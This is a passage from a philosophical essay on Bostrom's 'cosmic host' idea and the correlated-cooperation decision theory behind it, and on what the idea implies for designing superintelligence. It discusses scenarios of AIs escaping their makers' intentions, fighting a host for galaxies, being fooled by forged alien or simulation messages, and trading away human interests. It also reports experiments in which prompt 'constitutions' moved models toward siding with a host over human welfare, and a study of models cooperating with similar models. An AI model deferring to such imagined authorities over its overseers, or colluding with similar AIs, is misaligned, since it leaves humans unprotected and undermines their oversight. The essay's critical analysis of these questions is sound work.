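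Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) explains the strangest of these routes, coordination without contact, in detail. It begins with a 20-player game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, but two players are enough. Ana and Ben sit in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate, which gives the other player $5, or to defect, which gives the chooser $2. They get $5 each if both cooperate and $2 each if both defect. If only Ana cooperates, she gets nothing and Ben gets $7. Each is $2 better off defecting, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and according to standard game theory, both should defect.

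Now suppose Ben is an exact copy of Ana in an identical room. The reasoning that leads her to a choice will lead him to the same one, so the only possible results are $5 each and $2 each, and she seems to do better by cooperating. This can hold even if the copy is imperfect. Let p be the chance that Ben cooperates if Ana does, and r the chance that he cooperates if she defects. Her expected payoff is 5p if she cooperates and 5r + 2 if she defects, so cooperating is better when p − r is more than 0.4. If p is 0.8 and r is 0.2, she expects $4 from cooperating and $3 from defecting. If p is 0.6 and r is 0.4, she expects $3 from cooperating and $4 from defecting. Gloor (2017), in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, adds that only differences relevant to the decision matter. Ana and Ben must expect similar payoffs, but their buttons can be different colours.

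This correlated cooperation depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. Causal decision theorists tell people to consider only what their choices bring about, and Ana's choice does not affect Ben's. Evidential decision theorists tell her to consider what her choice indicates as well. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) explains that two evidential reasoners could cooperate if each thought the other would probably decide the same way, but that it would be foolish to cooperate with a causal reasoner, who would not cooperate in return. Oesterheld finds the case against the causal theory convincing, but he reports a survey in which about 30 per cent of philosophers took the causal side in the best-known test case and about 20 per cent took the evidential side. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour the causal side.

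Oesterheld thinks the argument matters more between distant civilisations than between neighbours. We usually know a good deal about our neighbours, and once Ana has reliable information about what Ben will do, she learns little more from her own choice. We have no such information about distant civilisations, and there may be an enormous number of them. Suppose a billion agents are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do. If we cooperate, we can expect ten million more of them to cooperate, even if nearly everyone else in the multiverse ignores the idea. For this to benefit us, we must care about what happens where they are, and they must care about what happens here. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, lists work up to 2025 in its *Overview* of this research but says that the subject is not currently one of its priorities.

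### Doubts about a cosmic order

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an online essay from March 2026, presents the assumptions behind Bostrom's argument as a ladder. It assumes that advanced minds are rational in some sense that we can reason about, that at least some of them can coordinate on a large scale, that they have stable preferences about the cosmos, that some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act, and that a superintelligence could discover what the preferences are. Each assumption depends on the ones before it. Someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all five together a chance of about 17 per cent. Some reasons to respect a host don't require all five assumptions. For example, a single simulator who rewards kindness would give us a prudential reason to be kind, even if it didn't coordinate with anybody.

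That simulator's wishes might not be norms, however. The essay distinguishes norms, which persist because many parties expect each other to comply, from domination, in which a stronger party imposes a rule while losing almost nothing. The more unequal power is in the cosmos, the more our reasons to obey become prudential rather than moral. The powerful already have more say in Bostrom's village, but its poorer families can form alliances or threaten to stop cooperating, while humanity may have nothing to threaten the host with.

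Many advanced civilisations might stay out of any cosmic order. They might hide for fear of attack, merge into their surroundings and stop expanding, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is colder and they can compute more efficiently. Others may think it wrong to interfere with anyone. If the cosmic host includes only the civilisations that want to influence others, and they are a small minority, it is less clear why their agreements should bind the rest. A shared policy of leaving others alone could be a norm, but it would require much less of us than the norms Bostrom has in mind.

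The essay's author also doubts that alien minds would converge. Dolphins and octopuses are intelligent without having anything like human technology, and minds that evolved elsewhere may not share our ideas about decisions, which would weaken the correlations that cooperation without contact depends on. Oesterheld has a partial answer. Agents can use the same decision theory while having completely different goals, and in a big enough multiverse even a tiny fraction of agents who reason alike is a very large number. But this supports cooperation only among those agents, and doesn't give them authority over everyone else.

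### Reasons to respect cosmic norms

Even if cosmic norms exist, we cannot ignore local ones, because our neighbours can punish us immediately. Bostrom explains why we might attend to both with the example of a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior manager. The senior manager has no direct power over the worker, but the worker should still learn what the senior manager wants, because it helps her predict how the junior manager will treat her.

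The example works if the junior manager is listening to the senior one, but no human society seems to take orders from a cosmic host, unless some religion is right. Bostrom replies that the higher norms could matter anyway. A person whose neighbours accuse her of breaking a local rule can argue that the rule conflicts with a higher one, as a villager might appeal to the law of the kingdom. He admits that this argument will probably fail if her neighbours would need long reflection to accept it. He suggests that when the two levels of norms conflict, we may have to behave like skilled diplomats.

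In the 2024 draft, Bostrom describes a more direct prudential reason to care about the host's norms. A host could base how it acts in its own regions on how it predicts we will act. If we care about suffering on distant planets, for example, the host might relieve more of it if it expects us to be kind here. People now outside the host's control may also come under it later, by meeting an advanced civilisation, by building a superintelligence or, on some religious views, by dying. Even a host that could already control us might choose not to. Bostrom compares such a host to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but refuse to inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it.

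Prudence does not make obedience right, so Bostrom adds three possible moral grounds for obeying. They imply different answers to Socrates' question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

On the constitutive ground, cosmic norms, or idealised versions of them, are part of what morality is, so some conduct is right because the host's norms require it. Only this ground needs the metaethics of "Base Camp for Mt. Ethics", because it takes the paper's claim that norms make moral statements true and applies it to the cosmos. It also brings back the might-makes-right objection on a larger scale. If the host's settled norms allowed strong civilisations to crush weak ones, crushing humanity would seem to be permissible by the highest standard. Bostrom says only that higher morality may require some care for those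 who are down. He could answer again that "wrong" is a rigid designator, but if human practices of blame fixed what the word refers to, the host's norms do not determine what is wrong in our sense.

The derivative ground starts from ordinary moral reasons to cooperate or defer. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, Bostrom says, a passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open even if she is strong enough to shut it. Similarly, a guest may have reason to follow odd house rules, and an immigrant to obey mildly harmful laws she had no part in making. The others' wishes make it wrong to shut the window because of a principle of respect, which those wishes did not create. This answer to Socrates also limits what a host can ask, so a guest who takes off her shoes on request does not have to help her host beat a servant.

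On the epistemic ground, moral truth is independent of anyone's norms, but the host is better than we are at finding it. The host favours an act because it is right, so its opinion is evidence for us, as a good doctor's is. Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be a more reliable judge of morality than the average member of the host. But we cannot ask the host, so we have to guess its opinions using the same judgement that this argument gives us reason to distrust. Bostrom thinks it can still help to imagine how a disinterested observer, or one with a different evolutionary origin, would see a dispute. We could also keep our options open until we know more, although the host may care about what we do now.

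Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, offers a sympathetic religious reading. He is a devout Mormon and a transhumanist, someone who hopes technology will take people beyond present human limits, and he restates Bostrom's conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host". In Mormon teaching, as he describes it, God gave up power over our world so that people could exercise agency and learn to become like God, much as Bostrom's farming parents hold back the serum. Cannon thinks it is incoherent to trust that humanity will become superhuman while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. He also expects minds of similar power to cooperate so fully that an observer could not tell their cooperation from compassion. If so, we would have less to fear from letting the host's norms define morality, but humans are far less powerful than the host, and cooperation among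 the powerful does not by itself protect weaker beings. Many believers also take the word "God" to imply goodness, whereas Bostrom defines the host by its power.

### What the host might want

Bostrom makes some guesses about what the norms are. We should avoid harming or disrespecting things around us that the host probably cares about. We should cooperate where everybody can gain, uphold the cosmic order and nudge it in good directions. We should contribute to a common pool by securing resources and later placing them under cosmic norms, which might mean preventing human extinction and building AI (Bostrom puts a question mark after this). And we should be modest, peace-loving, industrious and willing to listen. The full norms may be very abstract, but he thinks anyone might be able to understand a short version, such as "Gentle nurturing benevolence for Earthly things, and humility before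 the Higher things."

Almost any established community would want much of this from a newcomer, which is the best reason to think the guesses are roughly right. But a tyrant would also want compliance and humility, so we could guess that the host wants them without knowing whether it deserves them.

Bostrom thinks we may be entitled to some influence over cosmic norms. We could probably offer information and arguments freely, but if we simply prefer one norm to another, our influence would have to come out of a budget. We might earn that budget through our own strength and resources, or receive it under a cosmic welfare norm. A rule might also give each entity an allowance to use only for moral influence, or a generous member of the host might donate some of its own. He expects our share to be modest.

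His most everyday example is a bumblebee that strays into the house. He writes that one good reason to save it is "to play C with the great unknown", where C stands for "cooperate". The bee is an unlikely partner because it cannot reason about correlated choices, and Oesterheld argues that the special benefit of cooperating this way comes only from helping agents who can. The partners would have to be distant beings who care about creatures like bees, or who have to decide how to treat creatures as weak compared to them as bees are compared to us.

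Bostrom then says that cosmic cooperation seems worth some investment if it has "even a small chance" of working. If cooperating uses c units of resources and has a chance p of bringing a benefit worth b units, it is worth doing when pb is greater than c. For example, if it uses 1 unit and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing a benefit worth 10,000, the expected benefit is 10 units and the expected net gain is 9.

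However, the host might want the opposite of what we think. If there is a chance q that our act displeases it and causes a loss h, the expected gain is pb − qh − c. If q is also one in 1,000 and h is also 10,000, we expect to lose 1. If q is half as big, we expect to gain 4. A huge possible benefit therefore doesn't justify the act unless we have reason to think that the host is more likely to welcome it than to resent it, or that we would lose less by offending the host than we would gain by pleasing it. We may have such a reason in the bee's case, because few hosts seem likely to object to a rescue. It is much less clear that we have one for building AI, which could give the host a dangerous rival.

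Small chances of vast benefits also raise the problem of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that it outweighs your disbelief. Oesterheld denies that correlated cooperation is usually like this. If each of a million balls in a box has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains some blue balls, and a weak correlation with each of a billion agents is similarly likely to produce many cooperators. This reasoning requires the chances to be mostly independent. If the doubt is about whether evidential reasoning is correct at all, adding more agents does not help, because a single mistake would remove every benefit.

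Bostrom denies that a person who saves the bee must put a value on its life, multiply by the number of insects she could save, and devote herself to insects unless she finds a better cause. Yet his argument for cosmic cooperation seems to use the same kind of multiplication. By that reasoning, if one rescue is worth 9, a thousand would seem to be worth 9,000.

The two positions are compatible if the first few rescues bring most of the benefit. Perhaps they do, because distant cooperators care mainly about whether we are the kind of beings who help when it takes little effort. Bostrom comes close to this when he hopes that modest concern would be enough to help all lesser beings. In the 2024 draft, he also suggests that a hard maximising mindset might be wrong when approaching the host. But if the host values every bee equally, the thousandth rescue is worth as much as the first, and Bostrom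 needs some other reason to stop rescuing them. He lists Pascal's mugging and the "fanaticism" of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, among his questions for future research.

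## What would this mean for the design of superintelligence?

In note 41 of "Base Camp for Mt. Ethics", Bostrom suggests that AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, could partly aim at an AI that wants to be a good cosmic citizen. He adds that we might hope it will also care for its makers, as grown children care for ageing parents, and that even a little of this care might help us a great deal. He doesn't explain how much effort the AI should devote to humans, or what it should do if cosmic norms forbade it to help us.

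In "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", Bostrom develops this into a design goal. He compares us to parents, who have moral and prudential reasons to raise children who respect their community's norms. A good cosmic citizen would respect cosmic norms as its power grew and contribute to the wider order. It might also keep some resources for its own purposes. A superintelligence could therefore be a good cosmic citizen if it obeyed the host's norms and spent its own share on human welfare.

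The citizen would have limited influence over the norms. Bostrom lists several ways to divide this influence, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of free energy. Suppose one civilisation controls 1,000 units of energy and 99 others control one unit each. The large civilisation would have 1 per cent of the votes under the first rule and about 91 per cent under the second. Many humans would find the first rule fairer, but Bostrom thinks we should not insist on it if the cosmic order uses another. This is one of the hardest parts of his proposal to accept, because our AI might have to go along with a voting rule we consider unfair.

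If members of the host were fighting each other, the citizen might act as a peacemaker, much as neutral countries sometimes send humanitarian aid, promote the laws of war and propose settlements that leave both sides better off than more fighting would. Bostrom warns that clumsy meddling can do harm or drag the mediator into the war. He also recommends humility, and suggests that the host may judge how we reach a decision as well as the decision itself. He writes that "Game theory may be morally suspect", which seems at odds with the paper's reliance on civilisations predicting each other's choices and adjusting their own.

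### An AI that would shut itself down

Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence. If no member of the host can reach our part of the universe, cosmic norms have little effect here. Humans often don't know what those norms require or don't care, and we can do very little beyond Earth's surface. A superintelligence could learn more about the norms and act on them across much greater distances.

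As a limiting case, Bostrom imagines an AI so closely aligned with the host that it would shut itself down if it judged that the host would prefer it not to exist. He argues that this would greatly limit the host's potential losses. If a new superintelligence were equally likely to benefit the host by 10 units or harm it by 10, the average value of building one would be zero. If the AI always shut down in the bad cases before doing any damage, the average would rise to 5. If it recognised only 60 per cent of the bad cases, the average would be 3.

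The argument assumes that the builders have aligned the AI with the host, since an AI with other goals might refuse to shut down. Bostrom also concedes that ending an existing being could differ in value from never creating it. A more serious problem is that the shutdown protects the host but not us. An AI that would end its own existence to please the host might end ours too, and Bostrom does not discuss what it should do if the host preferred a universe without humans.

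### Whose wishes should the AI follow?

Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would follow humanity's idealised wishes, so it would respect cosmic norms if humanity would, on reflection, want to respect them. If humanity would still want every galaxy within reach, an AI following CEV would take them, whereas an AI designed to be a good cosmic citizen would take only as many as the host's norms allowed. The two designs could also work together, with cosmic norms setting the size of humanity's share and CEV determining how to use it.

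A more similar proposal is the "Hail Mary", which Bostrom put forward in 2014 and named after a desperate long pass in American football. If we cannot specify human values well enough for an AI to pursue them, we could build one that tries to do what superintelligences created by other civilisations would want. Those civilisations may have solved this problem, and their values may overlap with ours. Like the good cosmic citizen, this AI would have to work out the wishes of beings it had never met.

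But the reasons for deferring to strangers differ between the two proposals. The Hail Mary is a fallback for people who want a future that is good by human standards and cannot get it directly. In the 2024 draft, Bostrom thinks we may have reason to respect the host even if we could give an AI exactly the values we wanted, because insisting that our own norms prevail no matter what may be arrogant and unwise.

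### How many galaxies are enough?

Bostrom thinks the host may care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is. How cooperative it is could depend partly on its decision theory and partly on whether its goal is resource-satiable, meaning that a modest share of resources would largely meet it. He thinks human values are quite resource-satiable, because we would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 per cent chance of 100.

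An agent whose utility is proportional to the number of galaxies it has would be indifferent, since the sure galaxy gives it a utility of 1 and the gamble gives it an expected utility of 0.01 × 100 = 1. If its utility is instead the square root of that number, the sure galaxy still gives it a utility of 1, but the gamble's expected utility is only 0.01 × √100 = 0.1.

The host would find it easier to make peace with the second agent. Suppose either agent could fight the host for 100 galaxies, with an even chance of winning them all or getting none. The first would expect 50 galaxies from the fight, so it would reject any settlement that gave it fewer. The second would expect a utility of 0.5 × √100, or 5, the same as from 25 galaxies for certain, so it would accept any settlement that gave it more than 25.

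If AIs that escape their makers' intentions tend to have resource-hungry goals, the host might prefer us to solve alignment. But some human values are resource-hungry too. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, want to replace human bodies with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. An AI aligned with her could be as bad for the host as a misaligned one. Bostrom also suggests that it might be technically easier to give an AI a highly satiable goal than to align it fully with human wishes. That could satisfy the host without doing much for us, since an AI with modest goals might still not care what happens to humans.

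The host might even prefer us to fail at alignment. If most of its members are products of failed alignment, and such failures usually lead to the same goal, each new failure would give them an ally, even if that goal used a lot of resources. If failures can lead to several competing goals instead, a new misaligned AI might well be a rival, and the host may again want us to succeed. Bostrom does not say which is more likely.

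Bostrom also considers a reason to think that any AI we build would be fair to the host. Suppose the host consists of superintelligences built by civilisations like ours, and every goal we might give an AI is already common among them. Our AI would then seem to be another outcome of the same random process. Bostrom considers this inference very shaky, because some members may have different origins, and the norms may give more weight to powerful members. Besides, two AIs can have identically worded goals but aim for different outcomes. If each member seeks high reward for itself, another AI that does the same is of little use to the others. They might prefer an AI that seeks high reward for them.

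### Would the host want us to hurry?

Bostrom considers how the date of superintelligence might matter to the host. He tentatively treats the passage of time itself as comparatively unimportant, since a century is negligible on an astronomical scale. A later date could change the AI's character, though he cannot tell whether for better or worse. Researchers would have longer to solve alignment, but spare computing power might build up and make the eventual transition more explosive.

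Bostrom's main concern is therefore whether a delay makes it more likely that we never build superintelligence. He thinks most delays would, because humanity might go extinct or stagnate permanently while it waited, for example under a regime that used AI to censor dissent and detect forbidden thoughts. He accepts that there could be exceptions, such as a delay that prevented a race from ending in a war that destroyed our world.

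He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer about a year ahead of its closest competitor discovers how to build superintelligence and voluntarily waits while it double-checks its safety mechanisms. In the other, shortly before superintelligence becomes possible, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban the running of any advanced AI model. The developer's pause is likely to end when competitors catch up. The ban is more likely to become permanent, because public opinion might harden and the enforcement agencies might grow more powerful while it is in force.

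Bostrom suggests that the host may want a high probability that we both build superintelligence and make it a good cosmic citizen. Suppose that with no pause we have a 95 per cent chance of ever building it, and a 60 per cent chance that it turns out well if we do, so the chance of both is 57 per cent. Suppose also that the developer's pause and the ban would each raise the chance that it turns out well if built to 65 per cent, but the developer's pause would lower the chance of ever building it to 94.5 per cent and the ban would lower it to 85 per cent. The chance of both would then be about 61 per cent with the developer's pause and 55 per cent with the ban, so the host would favour the developer's pause and oppose the ban.

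But that calculation treats a bad superintelligence as no worse than none. If we count a good one as +1, a bad one as −1 and none as 0, the expected value is 0.19 with no pause, about 0.28 with the developer's pause and about 0.26 with the ban. With these values, even the ban is better than not pausing.

Bostrom qualifies his conclusion heavily. He thinks that, other things being equal, the host would disfavour delays that significantly increase the chance of never building superintelligence. If a delay would not have this effect, the host may prefer that we take the time to solve alignment, provided the resulting AI is friendly enough to the host. He adds that the draft does not try to cover everything relevant to an overall judgement.

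Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves these considerations out. He describes aliens, simulations, theology and trade between superintelligences as "arcane", meaning relevant and important but hard to understand. He argues from the interests of people alive today, who he assumes have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everybody's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent.

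Waiting may be better still if safety research reduces the danger. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ is the initial risk of catastrophe, and r is the continuous rate at which that risk falls. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best under the model. Suppose the initial risk is 20 per cent. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is about eight months. If it removes half, r is about 0.693 and the best wait is just over two and a half years. If it removes only 1 per cent, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

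More elaborate versions of the analysis often favour a pause of months or a few years once the technology exists, because researchers can then test the actual system. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". As in the 2024 draft, he prefers a voluntary pause by the leading developer to a global ban, but his argument now rests mainly on the deaths of people alive today, which he had thought comparatively unimportant to the host. He leaves out the interests of future generations and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

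### Who would speak for the host?

A company that wanted to build a good cosmic citizen would have to decide what its AI should treat as evidence about the host, and what the AI should do when that evidence was unclear. The evidence might include scripture, evolutionary biology or theories about simulations, and each choice could lead the AI to different norms. These are partly political decisions, and people would normally expect to argue about them. Presenting them as estimates of cosmic norms would make them harder to challenge, just as a village headman would be harder to challenge if he claimed to be enforcing the king's law and nobody else could reach the king.

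An impostor could exploit this too. He might forge a message from an alien civilisation, or convince the AI that it is in a simulation whose creators want it to obey him. Bostrom could reply that a good cosmic citizen would work out the norms from everything it knew instead of obeying anyone who claimed authority, and that a superintelligence would be much harder to fool than we are. But its less capable predecessors might be easier to fool, and developers could influence their beliefs during training. *What can we say about the cosmic host* raises the possibility that the idea of a cosmic host is mostly unfalsifiable. If so, an AI's overseers would have little evidence they could use to expose an impostor.

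Even an honest and accurate AI might trade human interests away. We might lose little if the host's norms allowed us one galaxy when we wanted ten, since our values are fairly satiable, but we would lose everything if the host wanted the solar system for another purpose. Designers could make human survival and basic welfare a fixed limit and let the AI defer to the host only within it. This fits Bostrom's wish that the AI look after its makers, though such an AI would not be fully aligned with the host. A host that respects its weaker neighbours would presumably accept this incomplete alignment.

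*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) puts human interests at the centre by proposing to teach AI systems a worldview called Simulation Theology. In this worldview, an AI's own continuation depends on human flourishing, so harming humanity would endanger the AI, and it could never take humanity's place in the world's purpose. An AI that believed this would have a selfish reason not to sacrifice us, but it would lose that reason if it stopped believing. A good cosmic citizen would be less vulnerable to a change in belief, because it is supposed to revise its views about the host as it learns more.

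### Tolerance without a host

Carlsmith, who commented on both of Bostrom's drafts, argues for much of the same restraint without relying on a host. He contrasts how we should act with Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He thinks we should be nicer than Clippy to agents with different values, which includes giving some weight to what they want simply because they want it. If aliens discovered that they were about to create us, he writes, we should be the sort of agents they would not need to fear the way people fear Clippy.

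Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose favourite way to spend their own money is making paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He uses this case to separate two fears about AI. One is that AIs will kill people and take their property, which would justify force in self-defence. The other is that they will use unclaimed resources for things we find worthless, which is more like two countries competing to settle empty land. He still thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if nearly all the reachable universe became paperclips.

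His tolerance has limits. He would not let people torture or enslave anyone, even in their own homes, and he doesn't think morality is only about satisfying everyone's preferences, partly because some people are sadists. He also criticises CEV for consulting only humans. Yudkowsky included all of humanity partly out of fairness, and Carlsmith thinks the same reasons could apply to intelligent AIs whose interests matter morally, if we already share the world with them.

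This approach would give designers much of the appeal of the good cosmic citizen, including its cooperation and restraint in using power. They would not have to guess who dominates the cosmos, and a cruel host would gain no moral authority from its strength. However, Carlsmith is mainly concerned with agents we meet or create, so he offers less guidance about distant civilisations. He also accepts that tolerance probably has to draw on specifically human values, which a host might not share. Still, the tolerance he describes is close to that of the passenger in Bostrom's example, who leaves the train window open because the others want it open. An AI built to be tolerant in this way would probably behave well towards a host if it found one.

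### Steering language models towards the host

In March 2026, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tested whether written instructions could make language models side with a cosmic host. Six simulated delegates revised a set of principles for AI behaviour. One delegate represented the host, and the others represented Kantian ethics, consequentialism, contractualism, virtue ethics and the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy. Language models combined the delegates' amendments into "constitutions" that expressed different degrees of confidence in the host. The experimenter then put a constitution in each model's prompt and gave the model 30 scenarios, usually three times each. The model had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's preferences.

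Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro Preview sided with the host in 18 per cent of its answers. That share rose by 17 points under a constitution that gave the host a 90 per cent chance of existing, and fell by 15 points under one that gave it a 10 per cent chance. Claude Opus 4.6 moved only 3 points towards the host under the 90 per cent constitution. With 90 answers from three runs of 30 scenarios, Gemini's 17-point rise is about 15 answers, while Claude's is about three and could easily be due to chance.

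Gemini moved further, by 25 points, under a constitution that didn't mention aliens or simulations but told the model to choose as if setting a policy for all agents who reason alike. This suggests that Gemini was responding to the decision theory and not just to talk of the cosmos. But this constitution also left out the instruction to prioritize preventing severe suffering, which could explain part of the difference. In one scenario, following the host meant letting trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models that had sided with the host changed their answers when a constitution included that instruction.

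Language models also wrote the scenarios, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and myth, so the tested models may have been imitating familiar stories. The experimenter did not test a constitution that was similar in length but had scrambled reasoning, which would have helped to distinguish reasoning from imitation. Training a model on a constitution might have a different effect from putting one in its prompt.

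The models are now out of date. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the month of the experiment. Its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, moved 12 points towards the host under the 90 per cent constitution and 26 points under the decision-theoretic one. AI companies have since replaced the other leading models.

A newer paper, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), studies the cooperation that the host idea partly relies on, though not the host itself. It reports that language models can become more cooperative when they receive signals that they are similar. One measure of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to a set of decision-theory questions. Two random policies would agree about 34 per cent of the time. One question asks what to do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, which was Ana's situation with Ben.
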